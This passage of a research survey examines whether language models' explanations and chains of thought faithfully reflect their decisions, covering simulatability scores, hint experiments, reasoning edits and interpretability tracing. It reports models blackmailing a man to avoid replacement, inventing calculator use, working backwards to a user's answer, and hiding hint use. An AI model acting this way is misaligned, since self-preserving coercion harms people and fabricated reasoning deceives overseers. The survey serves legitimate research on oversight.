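By this standard, reasoning written before a decision is no more informative than reasons given afterwards. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between the two. In the Qwen 3 family, models' explanations to users predicted decisions better than their chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest the length may have made the relevant criteria harder to find.

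### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The predictors may already have been wrong before reading the explanation, so the figure also includes explanations that merely failed to correct a mistake.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing against a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar principle of inaction. Both models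 chose the option that killed the men in both versions. Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per question from each model, so either reversal could be partly chance, but the principle of inaction did not determine both decisions.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her being an executive as the main reason. It changed its prediction for a woman who was black and divorced but otherwise identical. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it omitted something that affected the prediction. Because both features changed at once, we can't tell which of them made the difference.

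In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts, rather than hidden social biases. This is a fair reading of the income results, but it is less reassuring for the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. All the Gemma 3 models had negative scores on the dilemmas, as low as −30.4%, so their explanations made the predictors less accurate.

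### Which changes to test

These scores depend on how the researcher changes the inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared seven ways of altering yes/no questions, including adding background facts, replacing a key term and having another language model write a related question. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by six points on questions with added background, but lowered it by two points on questions written by GPT-3.5.

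Overall, the volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations mainly made these readers surer of predictions that were hardly any better. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

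Mayne and colleagues found a similar dependence. NSG fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ from the original. They also tested written questions designed to reveal social bias, which a language model altered, and NSG was only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The range of 11% to 37% therefore applies to small changes to tabular records, and explanations of other kinds of decision may score much lower.

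They answer that the choice of inputs is up to whoever designs the evaluation. Chen and colleagues likewise say that users and developers should choose the cases they care about. This is sensible, because a hospital has good reason to test explanations on patients like its own. But it means an NSG score can't be interpreted without knowing which cases produced it.

### What the observer already knows

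An observer can also predict a model's decisions by doing the same task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. On several datasets, the observers were right more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the possible answers. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so an observer who did the task perfectly would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the observers must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about it. Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, as Hase and Bansal did, is therefore not a complete safeguard, because an observer may independently make the same mistakes as the policy.

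The explanations had little effect on these observers. In a test where the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation listed "teeth" and "dentistry" as signs of a dentist, while another listed academic terms as signs that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues then replaced the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 1", so that the observers would need the explanations. A dummy explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for then scored best, so the result was another form of leakage.

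An obvious remedy is to tell the observer not to solve the task. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which applies NSG to multiple-choice questions, includes this instruction in its prompt, and Mayne and colleagues use similar prompts. But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told their observers to simulate the classifier, agreement generally fell. Their observers were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may follow the instruction better.

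NSG subtracts the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, which addresses the simplest version of this objection, but the size of the gain still depends on the predictor. Mayne and colleagues report that explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Hong and Roth found that explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 31 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. An observer who already knew everything about the policy would gain nothing from even a perfect explanation, so a low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

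Mayne and colleagues reply that their five predictors largely agreed on which models had the more informative explanations, scoring 0.75 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. The results also held up when they reworded the prompts, left out individual predictors or withheld the original question and answer from the baseline. This is good evidence that the explanations help and that the rough ranking of models is right, though the percentages themselves are less certain.

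Without explanations, every predictor expected changes too often. When the reference model's decision had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time, and the explanations reduced this to 20.4%. Mayne and colleagues see this as correcting a bias in the predictor. But any text supporting the original decision might lead a predictor to expect no change, even if the text is unrelated to the policy's criteria.

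### Self-explanations against other models' explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family and excluded predictors related to the models involved. If any text supporting the answer would do, the substitutes should work as well as the self-explanations.

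| Family of the reference model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations were better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. One example shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's focused on her low salary in an entry-level post despite her age and degree. When the input was changed to give her a higher degree and more time at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors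 were right about each model when they read its own explanation, and wrong when they read the other's.

However, the substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the improvement does not depend on the explanation coming from the model that made the decision. The models may share many criteria, so one model's reasons would be roughly true of another. Or the text may help in the generic way that the experiment was meant to rule out. The table can't distinguish these possibilities, so only the remaining two to four points are clear evidence that the explanations contain information about the particular model.

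Mayne and colleagues attribute this remainder to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. A model's access to its private reasoning could explain part of the remainder, but the Gemma 3 models do no private reasoning and still had an advantage, as did GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off.

The experiment does not establish their further conclusion that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The other models were explaining their own decisions and had no record of how the reference model had decided other cases. An external explainer that had studied thousands of the reference model's decisions might have identified the same criteria.

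### Whether models know their own decision rules

A fairer test gives the outsider the same evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how a model would behave when its input changed. Each model learnt from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. The outsider did as well as the model predicting itself, so there was no sign of privileged access.

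*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the opposite result for a different target. Its models learnt to describe internal computations, including the effects of altering a model's activations or removing part of its input. Models explained themselves better than other models could, even when the others were more capable. The two findings may be compatible, because a record of behaviour is equally available to both models, while a model may have some advantage in describing what happens inside it.

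Another experiment, discussed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), comes closer to asking a policy for its decision rule. Researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly set preference weights, and the models could then report those weights with some accuracy. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since untrained models' reports had almost no correlation with the true values. But the models may have learned a fact about their preferences during training and later recalled it, without observing how they decided. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

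A model that could accurately describe its own rule should also be able to identify what would change its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven language models. They used tables with two to four features and recorded each model's prediction for every possible combination of feature values, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked the model to alter a given case so that its prediction would be reversed, and checked the altered case in a fresh conversation.

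When asked for any change that would flip their prediction, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when asked how a house would have to differ for it to predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. This reveals almost nothing about where its threshold lies. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Unstable decisions did not cause these failures, since for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

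This result can be consistent with the positive results for NSG because the two tests require different information. A model may correctly cite blood pressure as an influence on its diagnosis but be unable to give the pressure at which the diagnosis would change. Its explanation would still help an observer in the later test, which described features in broad categories such as "normal blood pressure" and rarely required an exact threshold. The explanations seem to contain some information about which facts matter, but little about exactly how the model combines them.

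### Predicting from a correlate of the real cause

A false explanation can also predict well. In the earlier loan example, the income rule predicted 95% of ordinary decisions although the policy used only postcodes. If an observer could predict 70% of those decisions without help, the false rule would have an NSG of 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83, more than twice the best score in Mayne and colleagues' study.

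Drawing the changed inputs from real data makes this problem harder to detect. Features that are correlated in the world are also correlated in the test, so an observer can often predict correctly from the wrong feature. Mayne and colleagues reject an invented employee who holds an executive position on a very low salary, because no such person appears in the data. Yet that employee would help to show whether a model relies on rank or on pay. Real records can show this only if they include some people whose rank and pay don't match. So although realistic cases are the right ones for predicting how a policy will behave in use, finding out why it behaves that way sometimes requires unrealistic cases.

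An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict decisions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a complete list of a model's parameters, which would be a perfectly faithful account of the model but which no person could use to predict anything. They therefore treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness that also requires people to be able to use the explanation. Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations they tested were faithful, since an explanation can improve predictions and still be an after-the-fact justification.

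Mayne and colleagues can fairly reply that their test at least penalises explanations that predict the wrong behaviour. They also acknowledge that NSG is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A failed prediction is often more informative than a successful one. GPT-5.2's reversal is strong evidence against its principle of inaction, but if it had chosen to continue both times, the principle would have been only one of several possible reasons for its choices.

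## The view that the stated reason must have moved the decision

On the causal view, which Mendi and Bent hold, an explanation is faithful only if the decision depends on what the explanation cites. In the earlier loan example, the bank decides by postcode but the explanation cites income. Suppose a refused applicant gets a large pay rise and stays at the same address. The bank refuses again, so low income was not the reason for the refusal.

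A "stated reason" can be either the fact an explanation cites or the written reasoning itself, so researchers have two ways to test whether it moved the decision. They can change the fact in the input, as with the pay rise, or edit the chain of thought before the model answers. When a model reasons before it decides, the context x can affect the decision directly or through the reasoning e. Replacing x with an edited context x′ captures the combined effect of both routes, while replacing e with an edited text e′ and keeping x fixed isolates the effect of the text.

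Editing the input shows whether a fact affected the decision, and it works for any explanation, including one written after the decision. It doesn't show whether the fact affected the decision through the model's written reasoning. Editing the reasoning shows whether the model uses what it wrote, but not whether what it wrote is true. For example, a model might see a postcode it associates with refusal, write that the applicant's income is too low, and then refuse because of that sentence. Editing the sentence would change the decision, but raising the applicant's income in the input would not.

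### Influences that explanations leave out

Most tests of the input add something that changes the decision and then check whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) did this with prompts that contained a bias, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. The bias changed the answers while the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the bias seemed to affect the answers directly.

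Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such influences automatically. They gave one of their models a sentence about a man in a black suit playing with a symphony orchestra, and tested whether it would infer "a tall person in a suit". The model's answer was that the text left this open, with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit" in the second description, the answer changed to a contradiction. The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention the colour.

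On a set of commonsense questions, Atanasova and colleagues found an insertion of this kind for up to 59.04% of inputs. They tried many insertions per input, some from a trained editor and some at random, and counted the input if any one of them succeeded. A longer search would raise the figure, so, as they stress, it doesn't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. They also concede that an inserted word may make a model rely on some other part of the sentence, in which case an explanation that omits the word could still be faithful.

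Their other test avoids this difficulty because it checks the reasons that an explanation does give. A model generated the explanation that one statement did not settle whether another was true because "people are talking" does not mean "they are having a chat". Given only those two phrases, the same model classified the first as implying the second. When the task was to spot the sentence that contradicts common sense, up to 40.3% of explanations failed a similar test.

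Adding hints to multiple-choice questions later became the usual way to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

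*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. One hint only reordered the options and rarely had any effect. The five written hints changed 10,276 answers.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
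|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of classifier can also change such rates a lot, so there is no general figure for how often reasoning models leave out a hint. The differences between hints are more informative, as models mentioned an answer key or a grader more often than deferring to a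 professor or to their own supposed past answer.

Whether people see the hint acknowledged also depends on which text they read. In a rougher keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

An assistant that searches a user's files can pick up a cue that isn't in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this with 15 models. In one scenario, the model gives advice about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals the user's politics. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a search that the model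 appears to have run. The researchers checked whether the reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The user-tool gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The pattern is consistent across very different models, but it is weaker evidence about causes. Each scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would seem to follow the cue half the time, and the measured rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue. They also say that they measure whether the reasoning reports a decision, not whether it caused the answer.

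### Cutting, corrupting and planting reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer was already settled after the first sentence, the remaining sentences could not have produced it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

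They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2%. They changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, but the question still gave 24%. The model calculated 6% and chose the option 4.67%, so it was following the altered reasoning rather than the question.

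Two further tests altered the reasoning text. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit did not come simply from more computation before the answer. Rewording it made little difference, so the choice of words probably did not contain hidden useful information. These results make it more likely that when the model used the text, it used the meaning.

An answer that survives these edits is harder to interpret. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so editing its reasoning would usually leave the answer unchanged. Larger models also depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examined whether this pattern holds for other models. As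 its title suggests, a low score may only mean that the model is good at the task. A mathematician who already knows the answer can still write a correct derivation.

A model may also read a mistake and correct it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning of nine models on problems that all of them could solve. Their insertions included false facts, wrong steps, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and in some cases the reasoning became more than 200% longer. The inserted text affected what the models did, but someone comparing only the final answers would conclude that they had ignored it. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, rewording the reasoning lowered accuracy, because it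 tended to remove the expressions of doubt that help these models catch errors.

The edits may be the problem, since they can put a model in a situation it would never have reached by itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a scenario in which a model acting as an agent threatens to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect itself. The researchers tried to deter the blackmail by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning, such as one that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other chains of thought had almost no effect on average. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail entirely. Tests with handwritten edits can therefore greatly underestimate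 how much a model depends on its reasoning.

Macar and colleagues used the same method to test the models' stated motive. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" suggest that the model blackmails to survive. Because a model may write a deleted sentence again later, the researchers regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared anywhere. They then compared the outcomes with and without it using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003 for sentences about self-preservation, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

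They conclude that self-preservation probably does not meaningfully drive the blackmail. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that writing the sentence does not drive it. The threat to the model is still in the prompt, and it could influence the decision whether or not the model writes about it. To test the motive, the researchers would have to remove the threat.

Unnatural edits can have large effects, however. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which normally included Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then planted a thought at the start of the reasoning telling the model to avoid Einstein. The reason given was either extreme (the model hated humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). Across 50 such lists,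 the expected item appeared 56 to 93 percentage points less often. Because the planted thoughts were direct instructions, this shows that models will follow instructions placed in their reasoning, but not that their ordinary reasoning has as much influence.

When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the extreme planted reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and the plausible one in 14.2% to 70.9%. In the remaining cases they gave different reasons, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. Because the experimenters supplied the true cause, this is unusually direct evidence that an explanation given afterwards can be false. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every planted thought, even in the 26% of extreme cases and 44% of plausible ones where this model had still included the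 item and so had no omission to explain.

### Supplying the fact that was missing

When a model rejects an option, it often cites something the option lacks, which an experimenter can then supply. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, built an experiment on this idea. A model reads a question and several short profiles, picks one, and names another candidate it ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacks. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact, and Rastogi tested complaints that were true.

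In one case, the question was which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was shown six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010, and repeated the question in a new conversation. The model then chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

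Any added sentence might have drawn attention to the film, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant one of similar length, adapted from a text about Chilean football. The model kept its original choice and gave the same reason for rejecting the film. It also kept its original choice when Rastogi added each of the two sentences to the profile of *The Subterraneans*, a film it had not mentioned, and when asked again with no edit. The decision changed only when Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile of the film that the model had rejected for lacking it.

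The sentence about the director was not true of this film, but the test still works because the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. The new choice was poor, since the question was not about *The Hole in the Wall*, but it shows the model acting on its stated criterion.

The results are less clear over many questions. For each of the two edits, the table shows how often it drew the model to the edited option when the other did not. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second. Rastogi made 12 comparisons, so the p-values include a correction for the added chance of a false positive. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

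| Edits compared | First edit only | Second edit only | Odds ratio | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option (four options) | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.021 |
| The same, at an unmentioned option (four options) | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.243 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option (six options) | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.149 |
| The same, at an unmentioned option (six options) | 22 | 5 | 4.40 | 0.017 |
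| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or at an unmentioned option (six options) | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

The odds ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reason matters. It remains significant without the correction when any one of the three models is left out. But the net difference is 18 cases out of about 380, so the missing fact changed the choice in roughly one case in twenty. In the other cases the stated reason may still have been genuine, because an option can have several faults and fixing one may not make it the best.

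Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned option. If a model really needs a director's date of death, that date should help with any film whose profile lacks it. With four options, this comparison was not significant after the correction. With six options it was, but the result depended on one model, Mistral-7B. Three other models showed no significant effect at either location.

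In the strongest result, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the rejected option than when it was added to an unmentioned one. The rejected option is usually the runner-up, and before any edit the models gave it about twice the probability of the unmentioned option, so a smaller disturbance might be enough to make the model choose it. Rastogi could test this explanation properly in only one model, and the result was inconclusive. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, an experimenter could easily have mistaken this effect for proof that the stated reason was real.

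Location can't explain the ratio of 3.57, because both sentences in that comparison went into the same profile. Fluency might explain part of it, since the repairs read more naturally than sentences about Chilean football with a film's name inserted. Among the third of cases where the two were most similar in fluency, the ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Rastogi also points out that asking again produces a second decision. Even a result free of confounds would show only that the model is sensitive to the fact it named, not that the fact's absence caused the original rejection.

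### Whether an omission makes the other reasons false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any readable explanation leaves something out, and one that omits the hint may still give reasons that also affected the answer. A doctor who explains a diagnosis by the symptoms isn't lying if she leaves out that a colleague suggested it.

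The natural reply is that the hint matters more than the other influences. The experimenter picks a wrong answer at random, and the model switches to it only when the hint is present. The hint is therefore the main reason the model chose that answer rather than its usual one. Even if every sentence in the reasoning influenced the answer, the explanation would still mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a professor's opinion can sway the model. Leaving out the hint makes the explanation fail for this purpose, but it does not show that the stated reasons had no effect on the answer.

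Zaman and Srivastava therefore measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, and c and cₕ the chains of thought that each produces. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Suppose p is 0.10 for the plain question with its own reasoning. It rises to 0.30 when the hint is added and the reasoning stays the same, and to 0.35 when the hint is absent but the model receives the reasoning that the hint produced. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.25. With the hint about a professor, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three of the smaller models they tested, on every task, although they had selected reasoning that did not seem to mention the hint. (Their automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions, so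 some of it may have.)

This counts against the idea that the reasoning plays no part in the decision, but the effect could come from the stated answer alone. Lanham and colleagues note that models almost always state their answer in the last steps of a chain of thought. Reasoning that ends with "so the answer is B" will make B more likely wherever it is pasted, even if the earlier steps contribute nothing.

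Macar and colleagues have better evidence. They took 40 chains of thought that reached a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted each into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time. The model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often as the text grew, well before the text finally stated that answer. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. If they are right, the hints in hint experiments change the reasoning in ways a reader would not notice, and the changed reasoning helps produce the answer.

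Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model which omits a hint once may mention it on another attempt. They calculate the probability that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, this probability was close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. But it rises with k even if mentions are rare and random. If each attempt has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. They reply that the kind of hint must matter, because the rate barely rose for hints in metadata or visual marks. It may matter, but a very low chance per attempt would also keep the rate nearly flat. Users also normally see only one explanation.

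### Tasks that need the reasoning

The standard hints are also very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is (A)" can answer A without writing anything down first. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested what happens when using the hint takes work. One of its 131 clues was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The model has to count the 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056.

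Earlier tests used multiple-choice questions, on which a model can switch to the hinted answer by luck. The experimenter will then blame it for not mentioning a hint it never used. To reduce this risk, METR used hard math problems with whole-number answers and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

In 21,272 cases, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. The model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to say that it was using a clue in only three of them. A second language model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of all uses of a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of honest solutions. It caught about 99% even when the clues were easy and the reasoning often failed to acknowledge them, which suggests that incomplete reasoning can still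 reveal the use of a clue.

The figure of three cases depends on a generous standard that METR calls relaxed faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes because the calculation is visible, even though the dream is invented. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to write that it used the clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues. So when a task needs written reasoning, the text is good evidence of how the model reached its answer, but weaker evidence of where it got the idea. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored most of the clues.

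The results of Lanham and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their models relied most on written reasoning for the algebra and logic problems, where they did badly without it. In a separate set of addition problems, the models relied on it more as the sums became harder, and for any given sum, larger models relied on it less. As models improve, they can do more tasks without written reasoning, so a newer model may not need a chain of thought that its predecessor needed.

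Many of the decisions people most want explained require little step-by-step reasoning. A model can lean towards a user's political views or defer to a professor without any intermediate steps. In Young's experiment, the model's reasoning omitted the professor's opinion in nearly half the cases where that opinion had changed the answer.

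## The view that only evidence from inside the policy can settle it

A program that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 could store all 10,000 answers in a table. Another could add the ones, carry if necessary and then add the tens. The two would agree on every sum, so testing all their answers could not tell them apart. Yet "it carried the 1" would be true only of the second. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of mechanism by behaviour. In the loan example, by contrast, testing an applicant with a high income and a refused postcode could show which of the two rules was in use.

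People who hold the most demanding view of faithfulness conclude that a claim about a policy's reasoning must be checked against the policy's computation. In a neural network, the weights are numbers fixed by training, and the activations are numbers computed from those weights for a particular input. Researchers can record both, and they can change them to see how this affects the decision.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

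Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They considered its individual neurons too hard to interpret, so they trained a replacement model that roughly reproduces the original's activity with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer, and drew the result as an "attribution graph". To interpret the features used in arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotted where each feature was active.

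For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths that together gave 95. One path approximated the sum, going through a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, then a feature for a sum near 92. The other computed the exact last digit, going through a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table, for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, then a feature for a sum ending in 5.

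When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process of adjustment, and nothing makes its explanations match its method.

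The model's explanation would pass the behavioural tests. A reader who follows it arrives at 95, and can use the same method to predict the model's answer to any other sum the model gets right. The explanation is partly true, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The carried 1 is the only part of the explanation with no counterpart in the graph.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues test such hypotheses by changing the original model's activations. In their simplest example, the model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When they suppress the Texas features and activate those for California, the model answers "Sacramento".

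The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The model apparently added 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers substituted the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The same team's earlier interventions on plain sums also indicated that the two paths contribute separately.

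This is strong evidence that the model used the last-digit path. The evidence that it did not carry is weaker, because it depends on the graph having no carrying step, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The same method can distinguish real from invented working in a chain of thought. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. In another version, the user said the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine in written working that led to 4. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved its answer away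 from 0.8.

### Removing a reasoning step from the weights

A model may still use a fact that has been deleted from its chain of thought, because the fact can remain in its weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the fact from the weights. A model first writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question. The researchers split the text into sentences and make a separate copy of the model for each one. They train each copy for five rounds to make the main words of its sentence less probable, changing only the part of the network that earlier work had identified as a store of facts. Each copy then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, they count the whole chain as faithful.

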